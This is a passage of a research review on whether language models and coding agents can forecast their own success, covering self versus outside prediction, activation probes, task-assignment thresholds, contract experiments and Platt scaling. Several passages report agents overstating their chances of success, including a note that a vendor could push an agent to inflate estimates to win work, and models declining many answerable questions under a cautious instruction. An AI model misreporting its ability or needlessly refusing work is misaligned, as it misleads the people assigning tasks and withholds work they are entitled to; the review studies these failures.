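The forecasts have an AUROC of 0.98 for each agent. But the choice of agent matters only for the 20 bugs in the middle rows, where every forecast is 50%. Giving every bug to agent A would solve 50, and using the forecasts to assign bugs cannot improve on that, although a perfect assignment would solve 60. Similarly, on the terminal task token-auth-websocket, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B gave the same estimate, but only GLM-5.2 ever succeeded.

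### Self-prediction against outside prediction

The most direct test is to have a second model predict the first one's success. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk*, asked gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, to estimate its chance of solving each of 423 competition mathematics problems in one attempt. They then asked Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B to estimate gpt-oss-120b's chance of solving the same problems. Each problem was also labelled with one of ten difficulty tiers, which can be used to predict success without any model.

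| Predictor of gpt-oss-120b's success | Usable estimates | AUROC | AUROC of the tier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 329 | 0.859 | 0.773 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 423 | 0.768 | 0.756 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 423 | 0.743 | 0.756 |

The two outside models predicted success about as well as the difficulty tier did, and gpt-oss-120b predicted it clearly better. gpt-oss-120b gave no usable estimate for 94 problems, but their absence explains little of its lead, since the tier predicted success almost equally well with and without them. Yang and colleagues take the result as evidence that the model's self-assessment contains information that other models lack.

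Alternatively, gpt-oss-120b may simply have been better at mathematics than the two outsiders. On 72 of the 94 problems, its output reached the length limit before it gave an estimate, which suggests that it reasoned at length and may have started solving them. Half solving a problem provides a lot of information about a model's chances without requiring any special self-knowledge, and it might have provided an equally strong outsider with as much. The lead also nearly disappeared when Yang and colleagues had Gemma-3-27B attempt 833 problems. Its estimates of its own success had an AUROC of 0.787, against 0.765 for the tier alone.

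The estimates of gpt-oss-120b also allow a rare test of the hard–easy pattern before the attempt, because the tiers do not depend on the model's own results. Grouping the published figures into two halves of the difficulty scale gives:

| Tiers | Problems | Average estimate | Success rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 (easier) | 224 | 63% | 67% | −4 |
| 6–10 (harder) | 105 | 33% | 22% | +11 |

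The slope is about 0.7 and the crossover point is about 55%. The overconfidence on the harder problems is too large to be due to chance, but the underconfidence on the easier ones could be.

A fairer comparison of self-prediction with outside prediction gives each model both jobs. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B on about 10,000 past results from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. Each model learned to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly, and separately whether the other would. These are the AUROCs on new questions:

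| Predictor | Success of Qwen2.5-72B | Success of Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 |

Qwen predicted Llama's success slightly better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

The table is consistent with a small advantage for self-prediction. Qwen was the better predictor of both models, but its lead was larger when it predicted itself. Averaging across the two models cancels out differences in general skill and gives 0.755 for self-prediction and 0.743 for cross-prediction. The same calculation for two pairs of smaller models gives self-prediction leads of 0.009 and 0.005. An advantage of about 0.01 could be chance, and even if it is real, the choice of predictor matters more. When five small models judged themselves and one another without any training,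 Qwen3-8B was the best judge of each of the five, and Mistral-7B was the worst judge of itself.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models. This predictor, which was given both the questions and the answers, reached an AUROC of 0.867 on Qwen3-8B's own answers, compared with 0.835 for a version trained only on Qwen3-8B's record. It also did better on Phi-3-mini, whose record was not in its training data, than a predictor trained on that record (0.876 against 0.853). Part of its skill came from knowledge of the subjects, since it could check the answers. But training on many models also raised the accuracy of predictions from the question alone by about 2 percentage points.

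When a version of Xiao and colleagues' predictor saw only the question and the chosen option, leaving out the name of the model that had answered lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. This suggests that most of what can be predicted about a model's success is common to many models. For the team, a record of how several agents did on past bugs may therefore be more useful than an agent's estimate of its own chances, provided that the new bugs resemble the old ones. The predictor's estimates became much less well calibrated when it was moved from MMLU to trivia questions.

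### Allowing for rated difficulty

If a model's rating mostly reflects a task's general difficulty, it should add little to a prediction that already includes someone else's difficulty rating. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested this with the confidence and effort ratings of their 12 models. They measured how much each rating added by the increase in pseudo-R², which is 0 when a statistical model predicts no better than the overall success rate and 1 when it predicts every outcome correctly and with certainty.

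| Already in the prediction | Confidence, standard tasks | Effort, standard tasks | Confidence, hard tasks | Effort, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of prompt and response | 0.058 | 0.088 | 0.067 | 0.083 |
| Difficulty rated by people | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| Difficulty rated by people and by a language model | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.006 |

With both difficulty ratings included, confidence adds about a sixth as much predictive value as it does with only length included, and effort adds less than a tenth as much. Bhattacharyya and colleagues stress that confidence and effort still have some predictive value, which they regard as preliminary evidence that models may monitor themselves. But the remaining value is small, and some of it may reflect general difficulty that the outside ratings missed. The test can also miss self-knowledge, because a model that knows its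 own weaknesses will seem to track general difficulty if other models share them. The models gave all their confidence and effort ratings after answering, when they had the most information.

In the earlier comparison, effort ratings predicted success better than confidence ratings did, but they seem to reflect the task's difficulty even more. The 12 models ranked the standard tasks in nearly the same order of effort, with an agreement score of 0.83, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement. The score for confidence was 0.57. But larger models reported less effort for the same tasks, so the ratings depend partly on the model. That difference would help a team compare models by their average ratings, but it does not show that a model can identify the particular tasks that suit it.

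### Telling tasks apart and telling attempts apart

Agents often solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. An agent that states its confidence while working could therefore accurately judge the task's difficulty, how the current attempt is going, or both. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Ashutosh Hathidara measures these abilities separately with two versions of the AUROC.

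- *Between-task AUROC* replaces every stated confidence with the average for that task over all its attempts. It then measures how often steps from successful attempts score higher than steps from failed ones. Two steps from the same task always tie, so only differences between tasks count.
- *Within-task AUROC* uses only tasks on which the agent both succeeded and failed. For each one, it compares the confidence stated in successful attempts with the confidence stated in failed attempts, and then averages over the tasks.

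Suppose an agent attempts two bugs four times each, fixing the first three times and the second once. On every attempt, it estimates its chance of success at 75% for the first bug and 25% for the second, which exactly matches its success rates. Pairing each success with each failure gives 16 pairs. The success has the higher estimate in nine pairs, the lower in one, and an equal estimate in six, so the between-task AUROC is 0.75. The within-task AUROC is 0.5 because the agent gives the same estimate on every attempt at a given bug.

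Hathidara tested two sizes of Qwen2.5 on ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent does household tasks. The figures below cover the first three steps of each attempt, before any training to improve the estimates.

| | 7B agent | 14B agent |
|---|---|---|
| Between-task AUROC | 0.825 | 0.830 |
| Within-task AUROC | 0.606 | 0.456 |
| Tasks with both outcomes | 20 | 22 |

Both agents were good at predicting which tasks they would solve. The 7B agent was only slightly better than chance at predicting which attempts would succeed (95% interval 0.515 to 0.696), and the 14B agent was no better than chance.

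A low within-task AUROC is not a problem when the decision is made before the work starts. All attempts at a bug look the same at that point, so even an agent that knew its exact chances would score 0.5, like the one in the example. Within-task AUROC matters when the team has to decide whether to stop an attempt that is under way. A between-task AUROC of 0.825 does not show self-knowledge, because the agent may only have recognized tasks that most agents would fail.

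The 0.825 also depends on information that is unavailable before a task begins. In a check on 64 tasks with output randomness switched off, the 7B agent stated exactly 50% at the first step of every task. It began to rank the tasks only after the game had responded to its first action.

### Predicting success from activations

A model might have information about its chances of success that its stated estimates don't reflect. Much of the research on this goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before answering. They drew 30 answers to each question to measure how often the model got it right. In one version, the model stated a percentage when asked how confidently it could answer. In the other, an additional output called a value head converted the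 model's internal state into a probability.

Kadavath and colleagues described P(IK), the probability that a model knows the answer to a question, as being about the model itself, because different models know different things. But a model could also learn to predict P(IK) by recognizing obscure questions, which few models can answer.

Later researchers have usually left the model unchanged and trained a separate *probe*. As a model reads a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers, with the weights chosen to fit past successes and failures. *No Answer Needed* (2025) reports that such probes can predict from the question alone whether the answer will be correct. According to *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), they beat chance on trivia but did worse on mathematical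 reasoning.

Probes have also predicted success on coding tasks. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether a model's first program would pass its tests, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. The leading agents' stated estimates on SWE-bench Pro had an AUROC of at most 0.64, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

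Long reasoning makes a model's success harder to predict from its activations. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that for GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort, a linear probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.64 and a small neural network with 0.76. The two kinds of probe did about equally well at predicting how difficult people find the questions. This suggests that the model's chance of success and the difficulty for people are at least partly different signals.

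None of these results establishes self-knowledge, because a model's activations also encode the question's topic and wording. Prompt length is a weak baseline for judging a probe, and stronger baselines can match the probe's accuracy. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that run their input through the same layers repeatedly, and found that surface features predicted success across questions about as well as activations did. The activations still helped distinguish between two answers to the same question, but that is closer to tracking how an attempt is going, which an estimate made beforehand cannot do.

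#### Questions on which models disagree

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own activations predict its success better than other models' activations do. They gave three models of similar size the same questions and trained probes to predict each model's success from its own activations and from those of the others. Over all the questions, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, and on those questions, signs that one model will succeed are also signs that the other will.

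The researchers therefore kept the same probes but tested them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations predicted its success better than the other model's did in every comparison. On mathematical questions, they had no advantage. The factual advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which fits the idea that it depends on whether the model retrieves the fact. The two kinds of question may differ because models vary in which facts they have memorized, while the difficulty of a mathematical problem seems to depend mostly on the problem.

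This is the best evidence of privileged self-knowledge about success, but the effect is small. With a larger model added to the comparison and the best layer chosen for each probe, the advantage on two of the three factual sets ranged from 0.01 to 0.08. The published figures imply that probes on a model's own activations had AUROCs of only about 0.53 to 0.61 on these questions. The design also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because when the two models disagree, any sign in the other model's activations that it will succeed or fail predicts the wrong result for the first model.

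The choice of model matters on exactly these questions, yet even with direct access to a model's activations, predictions were little better than chance. Ashuach and colleagues did not test coding, which requires both reasoning and remembered facts about software, so it is unclear whether a coding agent's activations would offer any advantage.

### Introspection and decisions without stated estimates

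Researchers have found stronger signs of self-knowledge when they ask models to predict their own behavior. Binder and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict what they would do in hypothetical situations. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), each model predicted its own behavior better than other models did, even when the others had been trained on records of that behavior. Ashuach and colleagues note that this advantage often held only in simple settings and did not reliably extend to unfamiliar tasks.

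A model can also predict its answer without knowing whether that answer is right. It might correctly predict that it will name Sydney as the capital of Australia, but wrongly expect that answer to be correct.

Christopher Ackerman used the Delegate Game, described in *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, to test models' knowledge of their own success without asking for a probability. In the game, a model can answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate whose past results it has seen, and its goal is the highest total score for the team. Ackerman first recorded which questions the model could answer alone, then measured how closely its decisions followed that record.

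Most of the models chose better than chance, but the correlation between their decisions and their earlier results never exceeded 0.32. For a model that knows half the answers and delegates half the questions, a correlation of 0.32 would mean making the right choice on 66% of the questions, compared with 50% by guessing.

Some of that success could come from features such as the length of the question. After Ackerman controlled for several of these, Grok-3, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and two Claude Sonnet models still showed a significant link on all four sets of questions. The models also seemed to rely on signs of general difficulty even when those signs did not predict what they knew. Ackerman did not control for whether other models could answer the same questions, so the remaining link may reflect difficulty that all the models share.

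## Experiments in which the estimate decides who does the task

To choose between the agent and an engineer, the team has to weigh the agent's chance of success against the stakes. Suppose the team gains *G* if the agent fixes the bug, loses *L* if it fails, and would get a value of *v* from the alternative, which here is the engineer. If the agent's true chance of success is *p*, giving it the bug is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is more than *v* when

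*p* > (*L* + *v*)/(*G* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the threshold. Say a fixed bug is worth $200 and a bad patch does $100 of damage. The engineer would certainly fix the bug but would spend $120 worth of time on it, so *v* is $80. The threshold is then 180/300, or 60%.

On average, a wrong assignment costs the team *G* + *L* times the distance between the true chance and the threshold. Giving the agent a bug it has a 55% chance of fixing costs $15, while giving it one with a 10% chance costs $150. Small errors in an estimate therefore matter little, because they change the decision only for bugs close to the threshold.

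The threshold also depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose a reviewer always catches a bad patch, at a cost of $30, and the engineer then fixes the bug. A failure still leaves the team with $50, so *L* in the formula becomes −$50 and the threshold falls to 30/150, or 20%. Cheap and reliable checking makes it worth trying the agent on most bugs, so the advance estimate matters less.

### Cut-offs for distorted estimates

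If the agent's estimates follow the line *c* = 0.4 + 0.5*p*, the earlier example of the hard–easy pattern, and the team applies its threshold directly to them, it selects the wrong bugs.

| Chance of success the team requires | Lowest true chance admitted by the same cut-off on the estimate | Correct cut-off on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 55% |
| 60% | 40% | 70% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
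| 95% | no bug admitted | 87.5% |

With a cut-off of 60%, the team gives the agent bugs that it has only a 40% chance of fixing. With a cut-off of 95%, the team gives it no bugs at all, because the agent states 90% even for a bug it is certain to fix. The team gives the agent too much work when the cut-off is below the crossover point of 80%, and too little when it is above.

Both errors can occur in the same backlog, because the threshold changes with the bug. A trivial bug might take $10 of the engineer's time, and a bad patch for it might do $10 of damage, so the threshold is about 95%. A hard bug might take $200 of the engineer's time, so that *v* is zero, and with $100 of damage the threshold is 33%. If the agent has a 99% chance of fixing the trivial bug, its estimate is 89.5% and the engineer gets the work, which leaves the team about $8 worse off than if the agent had done it. If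 the agent has a 10% chance of fixing the hard bug, its estimate is 45% and it gets the work, which leaves the team about $70 worse off than if the engineer had done it. With these numbers, overconfidence on hard bugs costs the team much more than underconfidence on easy ones.

As the example of the ten bugs showed, shifting the cut-off can make up for bad calibration but not for poor ranking. In the example of the 400 bugs, the agent fixed 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, and it used an unreliable clue to state its chance of success as either 75% or 45%. At the original stakes, giving all 400 bugs to either the agent or engineers is worth $32,000. Giving the agent only the bugs it rated at 75% is worth $41,000, and knowing exactly which bugs were easy would raise that to $50,000. If the agent had stated 95% and 85% instead of 75% and 45%, a cut-off of 90% would recover the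 whole $41,000, but no cut-off would bring the team closer to $50,000.

The team should work out the shift from the agent's success rate at each stated estimate, not from the line that relates average estimates to true difficulty. For the 400 bugs that line is *c* = 0.45 + 0.25*p*, so a team that required an 80% chance would set its cut-off at 65% and give the agent the bugs rated at 75%, of which it fixes only 75%. The table above works because it assumes that the agent knows its exact chance and distorts it in the same way every time.

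### Comparing the estimates of different systems

When several agents are available, giving each task to the one that states the highest chance of success favors agents that exaggerate. In the invented example below, agent A is calibrated and agent B exaggerates.

| Bugs | A's estimate | A's true chance | B's estimate | B's true chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 interface bugs | 80% | 80% | 85% | 30% |
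| 50 database bugs | 40% | 40% | 95% | 70% |

Agent B gets all 100 bugs and fixes about 50, fewer than the 60 that A would have fixed alone. B's estimates are still useful, because B does much better on the bugs it rates at 95%. If the team first replaces each estimate with the agent's past success rate on bugs it gave that estimate, A gets the interface bugs, B gets the database bugs, and together they fix 75.

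In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro's advance estimates averaged 99%, so it would have received almost every task if each went to the model with the highest estimate, even though it solved the fewest of the three models. A company paid for each task assigned to its agent would also have a reason to make the agent give higher estimates.

### Contracts with a penalty for failure

Barkan and colleagues used simulated work contracts to test how models' estimates of their own success affect their decisions and the outcomes. Each model received nine offers in sequence, each for a short programming task from BigCodeBench. A model earned $1 if its code passed the tests, lost $1 if the code failed, and earned nothing if it declined the contract. With *G* = *L* = 1 and *v* = 0, the threshold for accepting is 50%.

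Each task was one that either all the original models had solved or none had. The researchers ran 512 trials, one for every order of solvable and unsolvable tasks over nine offers, so half of all offers were for solvable tasks. On average, accepting every offer would earn nothing, and accepting only the solvable tasks would earn 50 cents per offer. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined in the same reply. It could see its earlier offers, code and results, but it never learned whether it would have succeeded at tasks it declined.

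At the ninth offer, every model's average estimate was still above 50%, although each could do only half the tasks. After failures, GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or choices, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates somewhat and accepted far fewer contracts. Its acceptance rate reached the ideal of about 50% by the fifth offer, and its profit rose. Profits also rose greatly for the other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5.

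These models earned more mainly by declining more tasks, since their ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones improved only slightly or not at all. In an invented example, a model that accepts 95% of the solvable tasks and 80% of the unsolvable ones makes 7.5 cents an offer. If it instead accepts 65% of the solvable tasks and 35% of the unsolvable ones, it makes 15 cents. The same ranking of the tasks, with an AUROC of about 0.7, can produce both sets of choices. The models that profited had in effect raised their cut-off for accepting tasks, and a team that kept records could have done this for them.

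For each level of accumulated profit, Barkan and colleagues found the cut-off in stated probability that best separated the offers a model accepted from those it declined. These cut-offs accounted for nearly all of every model's decisions. The researchers conclude that the models decided more or less rationally and lost money because their estimates were too high. But each model wrote its estimate immediately before its decision, so it may have made the decision agree with the estimate. The result doesn't show that a model would rely on the same estimate if nobody had asked for it.

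Barkan and colleagues also conclude that every model was averse to risk, because the models' cut-offs were higher than those that would maximize average profit if their estimates were accurate. For instance, a model that is indifferent between accepting and declining a contract at 70% behaves as if losing a dollar mattered 2.3 times as much as gaining one. But a high cut-off may instead correct for inflated estimates. If a model solves only half of the tasks that it rates at 70%, then a cut-off of 70% maximizes average profit. The instructions also told the models to decline any contract on which they were not confident, which would raise the cut-off whatever their attitude to risk.

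A real backlog would probably be harder to sort, because the experiment used only tasks that either all or none of the original models could do. A model could therefore choose well based on a task's general difficulty, without information about its own strengths. The researchers also switched off hidden reasoning, as they had in their other experiment with these short tasks.

### Declining to answer

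Bhattacharyya and colleagues let models decline questions from their hard set. In some conditions, the model first had to reflect on its confidence, the effort required, its ability, or all three. The table shows each model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer.

| Condition | GPT 5.2 mini | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer | 38.5% | 28.2% | 38.2% | 52.4% |
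| May decline | 44.8% | 32.2% | 44.4% | 52.5% |
| Reflects on confidence first | 45.6% | 35.2% | 45.7% | 52.8% |
| Reflects on effort first | 45.7% | 39.4% | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Reflects on all three first | 45.8% | 41.5% | 53.4% | 53.2% |

Claude's accuracy rose by 13 points, 4 from permission to decline and 9 from reflection. Nearly all of GPT's gain came from permission to decline. Two open-weight models, from the Qwen and Llama families, gained less than 3 points under any condition.

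A model can raise its accuracy on the questions it answers by declining nearly all of them, so the researchers also report an F1 score, which combines the share of declined questions that the model would have got wrong with the share of its would-be errors that it declined. Claude's score rose from 0.32 with permission alone to 0.58 after reflection on all three. If its choices were at least as good as random ones, it avoided about 20% of its errors at 0.32 and 41% to 49% at 0.58. Gemini's score of 0.05 means that it avoided only about 3% of its errors.

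Declining questions cannot explain all of the improvement. With an F1 score of 0.48, DeepSeek could have reached at most 47% accuracy by declining questions, but it reached 53.4%. Claude's result was slightly above its limit of about 40%. Reflecting on a question before answering it probably also improved some answers, although averaging the scores over different kinds of task could account for part of the difference.

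The contract experiment awards a dollar for each right answer and deducts a dollar for each wrong one. Under those terms, even Claude's best result, 41.5% accuracy, would lose an average of 17 cents per question answered.

Gemini's ratings before answering became more informative when it reflected on effort and ability, but its decisions did not follow them. A model that gives informative estimates may therefore still make poor decisions. A team can avoid this problem by asking the model for the estimate and applying the threshold in its own software.

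#### Whether confidence causes a model to decline

A model might decline a question because of the topic or wording, regardless of its confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions. They first made GPT-4o answer every question and recorded the probability it gave to its chosen option, rescaled to match its success rate on other questions. They then asked the same questions with declining as a fifth option. The recorded probabilities were far better than the questions' difficulty or wording at predicting which ones GPT-4o would decline.

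GPT-4o was instructed that it was better to be safe than sorry, and it was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%. By the assignment rule, if declining has a value of zero, that threshold suits someone who loses 3.3 times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one. Accuracy on the answered questions rose from 63.7% to 69.1%, but right answers fell from 637 to 300 and wrong ones from 363 to 134. Giving up 337 right answers to avoid 229 wrong ones is worthwhile only if the loss from a wrong answer is at least 1.5 times the gain from a right one.

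To test whether confidence affects the decision to answer, Kumaran and colleagues altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They measured how the activations differed between questions on which the model was more and less confident, then added or subtracted that difference while it processed new questions. Gemma declined 66.5% of the questions when they lowered its confidence as far as they tried, and 7.0% when they raised it. This is strong evidence that something in those activations controls the decision. But the researchers had defined high confidence by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of declining, so they may partly have changed the model's tendency to decline directly.

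The models followed explicit thresholds only loosely. In another condition, the prompt told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a given percentage. A formula fitted to its choices showed that when the prompt set the threshold at 46%, the actual cut-off was about 80%, and that a stated threshold of 60% would give a cut-off of about 88%. Under the original wording, Gemma rarely declined to answer unless the threshold was very high. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases, 13 of which made it decline more than 80% of the questions at a threshold of 100%, and used the one that made it decline most often. This sensitivity to wording is another reason for a team to apply the threshold outside the model, although these experiments tested confidence in answers to short questions, not forecasts of longer work.

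### Choosing between one attempt and self-correction

Yang and colleagues also used gpt-oss-120b's advance estimates for the 423 mathematics problems to decide how much work the model should do on each one. If the model estimated at least a 70% chance of solving a problem directly, it made one direct attempt. If the estimate was lower or missing, it used self-correction, repeatedly checking and revising its work. The researchers had chosen the 70% threshold using other problems. They measured the amount of work in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

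| Method | Problems solved | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Always one direct attempt | 56.3% | 18,200 |
| Advance estimate decides | 78.0% | 45,000 |
| Always self-correction | 78.5% | 47,600 |
| Model picks the method itself | 73.8% | 71,300 |
| Always a planner, an executor and a reviewer | 84.9% | 401,900 |
| Always a discussion among several agents | 88.9% | 622,100 |

The main comparison in the paper is with letting the model choose its own method, which solved fewer problems and used more tokens. Compared with the harder standard of always using self-correction, using the estimate saved about 5% of the tokens but solved two fewer problems. A random mixture of direct attempts and self-correction with the same average token use would have solved about 76.5% of the problems, so the estimates added around 1.5 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

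The estimates ranked the problems well, with an AUROC of 0.859, so poor ranking does not explain this modest result. The published error rates imply that a direct attempt could solve 238 of the problems, but the rule used a direct attempt for only about 92 of them. It sent the other 146 to self-correction, about 66 because the model had produced no usable estimate and about 80 because the estimate was below 70%. The rule also saved only about 12,000 tokens per problem it left to a direct attempt, less than half the average difference between the two methods. Self-correction probably uses fewer tokens when the first answer is already right. If so, the problems that the estimate identifies as easy are the ones where skipping self-correction saves the least.

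The rule should also depend on how much self-correction would raise the chance of success, but it uses the chance of succeeding directly, which does not measure that gain. The next table groups the 329 problems with usable estimates by the cheapest method that solved them.

| Estimate | Problems | Direct attempt | Self-correction | Several roles or agents | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 29 | 14% | 28% | 34% | 24% |
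| 20–40% | 104 | 22% | 40% | 24% | 13% |
| 40–60% | 70 | 49% | 30% | 20% | 1% |
| 60–80% | 52 | 75% | 15% | 6% | 4% |
| 80–100% | 74 | 97% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

High estimates were a good reason to stay with one attempt. Low estimates gave little guidance about what to do instead, because problems with estimates below 20% were split among all four outcomes. Yang and colleagues also asked the model for its chance of success under each method, which should have provided that guidance. A rule based on those four numbers solved as many problems as the simpler rule but used 52,900 tokens.

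The approach may not work in other subjects. When gpt-oss-120b rated its finished answers, its estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.88 in mathematics, but only 0.58 and 0.61 on two versions of a biology test. Estimates made before answering would have to be better than these to be of much use in biology.

### Handing over midway

A team can also let a cheap model start a task and pass it to a stronger one if the work seems to be going badly. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a threshold for this. Let *b* be the cheap model's current chance of success and *q* the stronger model's. Let *L* be the loss from a wrong result, *h* the cost of handing over and *k* the cost of letting the cheap model finish. Finishing costs *k* + (1 − *b*)*L* on average and handing over costs *h* + (1 − *q*)*L*, so the task should change hands when

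*b* < *q* − *h*/*L* + *k*/*L*

This is the same assignment rule, with every outcome counted as a cost. If the stronger model succeeds 90% of the time and calling it costs 15% as much as an error, the weaker model's finished answer should be kept only when its estimated chance of being correct is above 75%.

The formula compares handing a task over now with never handing it over, so it ignores the option of waiting for more evidence. In a simulation by Shaikh, the cheap model began with a 60% chance of success, below the formula's first-step threshold of 83%, so it handed over 62% of the tasks almost immediately. Under a rule that accounted for future evidence, it handed over only 40% in total, with lower cost and higher accuracy.

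Shaikh then tried a simpler version on 257 short Python tasks, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the junior and a 7-billion-parameter model as the senior. The junior solved 62.3% of the tasks alone and the senior 80.9%. As the junior wrote, a statistical predictor used its token probabilities to estimate its chance of success, and handed the task to the senior when the estimate fell below 50%. This happened on 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and the pair solved 74.7%. Handing over the same share of tasks at random would have given about 69%.

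Waiting until the junior had finished before deciding whether to hand over the task gave the same accuracy as deciding early, but used about 40% more tokens. The early hand-overs used slightly fewer tokens than the junior working alone, although each token from the larger model costs more. The possible gain from handing over was limited because the senior could solve only 54 of the 97 tasks that the junior failed.

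This success does not extend to the stated estimates of coding agents, which mostly failed to separate good runs from bad ones during the work. Shaikh's predictor learned from labelled examples and used token probabilities that many commercial systems do not provide. Its AUROC was 0.51 at the start of a task and reached 0.76 only at the end, so it would have been useless as an advance estimate. It also made confident mistakes. When Shaikh made up to 30% of the failing tasks in the simulation look like successes, accuracy fell from 95% to 86%, and the rule handed over fewer tasks although it should have handed over more.

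### Assigning tasks from past results

The team could also ignore the agents' stated estimates and learn from their track records which agent does best on which kind of task. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) studies this approach when each agent, human or machine, can take only a fixed share of the work.

Even a perfectly accurate estimate of one agent's success is not enough to assign tasks well when an agent can take only a limited number of them. For example, a strong agent may be able to take only 50 of 100 bugs, leaving the rest to a weak agent.

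| Bugs | Strong agent's chance | Weak agent's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 95% | 90% |
| 50 hard | 60% | 20% |

The two agents fix 57.5 bugs on average if the strong agent gets the bugs it is most likely to fix, which are the easy ones, and 75 if it gets the hard ones, where its advantage over the other agent is greatest. The second approach follows a rule that Wu and colleagues prove is best for any number of agents. The rule subtracts a fixed amount from each agent's chance of success, larger for agents whose time is scarcer, and gives the task to the agent with the highest remainder.

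One system learns the chances of success as it assigns tasks, using the features of each task and the result of each assignment. One test used two classifiers of medical images, trained on data from different hospitals and tested on images from a third. When each classifier took half the images, the learned assignment policies had an error rate of about 23%, better than random assignment with the same shares. The error rate was 16% for an optimistic benchmark that used all the results in advance and had no workload limits. The learned policies also beat random assignment when tasks were divided between pairs of language models, or between a person and an image classifier.

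Random assignment is a weak standard, and the experiments did not include the agents' own estimates, so they do not show which source of information is better. Yang and colleagues compared the two sources on their mathematics problems. A router trained on the text and difficulty labels of earlier problems solved 61.2% with 41,600 tokens, while the rule based on the model's estimate solved 78.0% with 45,000. But the router was a poor one, since a random mixture of direct attempts and self-correction would have solved about 74% with the same number of tokens as the router. It had been trained to identify the method that would solve a problem with the fewest tokens, rather than to solve as many problems as possible for a given number of tokens.

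A team that learns from results sees only the results of the assignments it made, so if it stops giving hard bugs to its agent, it will not notice when a new version can fix them. The fixed shares in Wu and colleagues' system partly solve this problem because every agent keeps receiving some tasks. In their experiments, policies that always followed the current best guess did about as well as policies that deliberately tried uncertain assignments.

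## Correcting the estimates by rescaling, prompting and training

The team could try to improve the agent's estimates before relying on them. A remedy can correct the estimates' level, improve how they rank the bugs, or both, but many remedies correct only the level.

### Rescaling with a formula

The cheapest remedy leaves the agent alone and converts its estimates with a formula fitted to past results. A common choice is *Platt scaling*, named after the computer scientist John Platt. It works with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an estimate of 80% becomes odds of 4. The steps are:

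1. Collect the agent's past estimates and their outcomes.
2. Convert each estimate *c* to log-odds, ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)).
3. Find the two numbers *A* and *B* for which the corrected log-odds, *A* · ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)) + *B*, make the recorded outcomes most probable.
4. Apply the same *A* and *B* to every new estimate and convert the result back to a probability.

*B* moves all the estimates up or down. *A* spreads them apart if it is above 1 and pulls them together if it is below 1. If the fit gives *A* = 2 and *B* = −1.39, the corrected odds are the square of the stated odds, divided by 4.

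| Stated | Stated odds | Corrected odds | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 67% | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 80% | 4 | 4 | 80% |
| 89% | 8 | 16 | 94% |

This agent was overconfident below 80% and underconfident above it, and the formula removes both errors. Platt scaling can therefore correct a hard–easy pattern that comes from a distorted scale, but not one that comes from poor information. The agent in the 400-bug example stated 75% or 45% and was already calibrated, so the fit would give *A* = 1 and *B* = 0, leaving the estimates and the pattern unchanged.

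Platt scaling also cannot improve the ranking. As long as *A* is positive, the higher of two estimates stays higher, so the AUROC is unchanged. When Kaddour and colleagues applied it to GPT-5.2-Codex's after-the-fact estimates, the ECE fell from 42 points to 1, but the AUROC remained 0.58. The corrected estimates were accurate on average but still nearly useless for choosing between patches. With a success rate of 35% and an AUROC of 0.58, about 95% of them would lie between 23% and 48%, assuming that the scores of good and bad patches follow normal curves of equal width. A team using these estimates to decide which patches to accept would reject practically all of them at a threshold of 60% and accept practically all of them at 20%.

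The 1-point error also makes the formula look more accurate than it is. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would usually show a larger error on 100 new tasks by chance, so the researchers probably fitted and tested the formula on the same tasks.

#### A different mix of tasks

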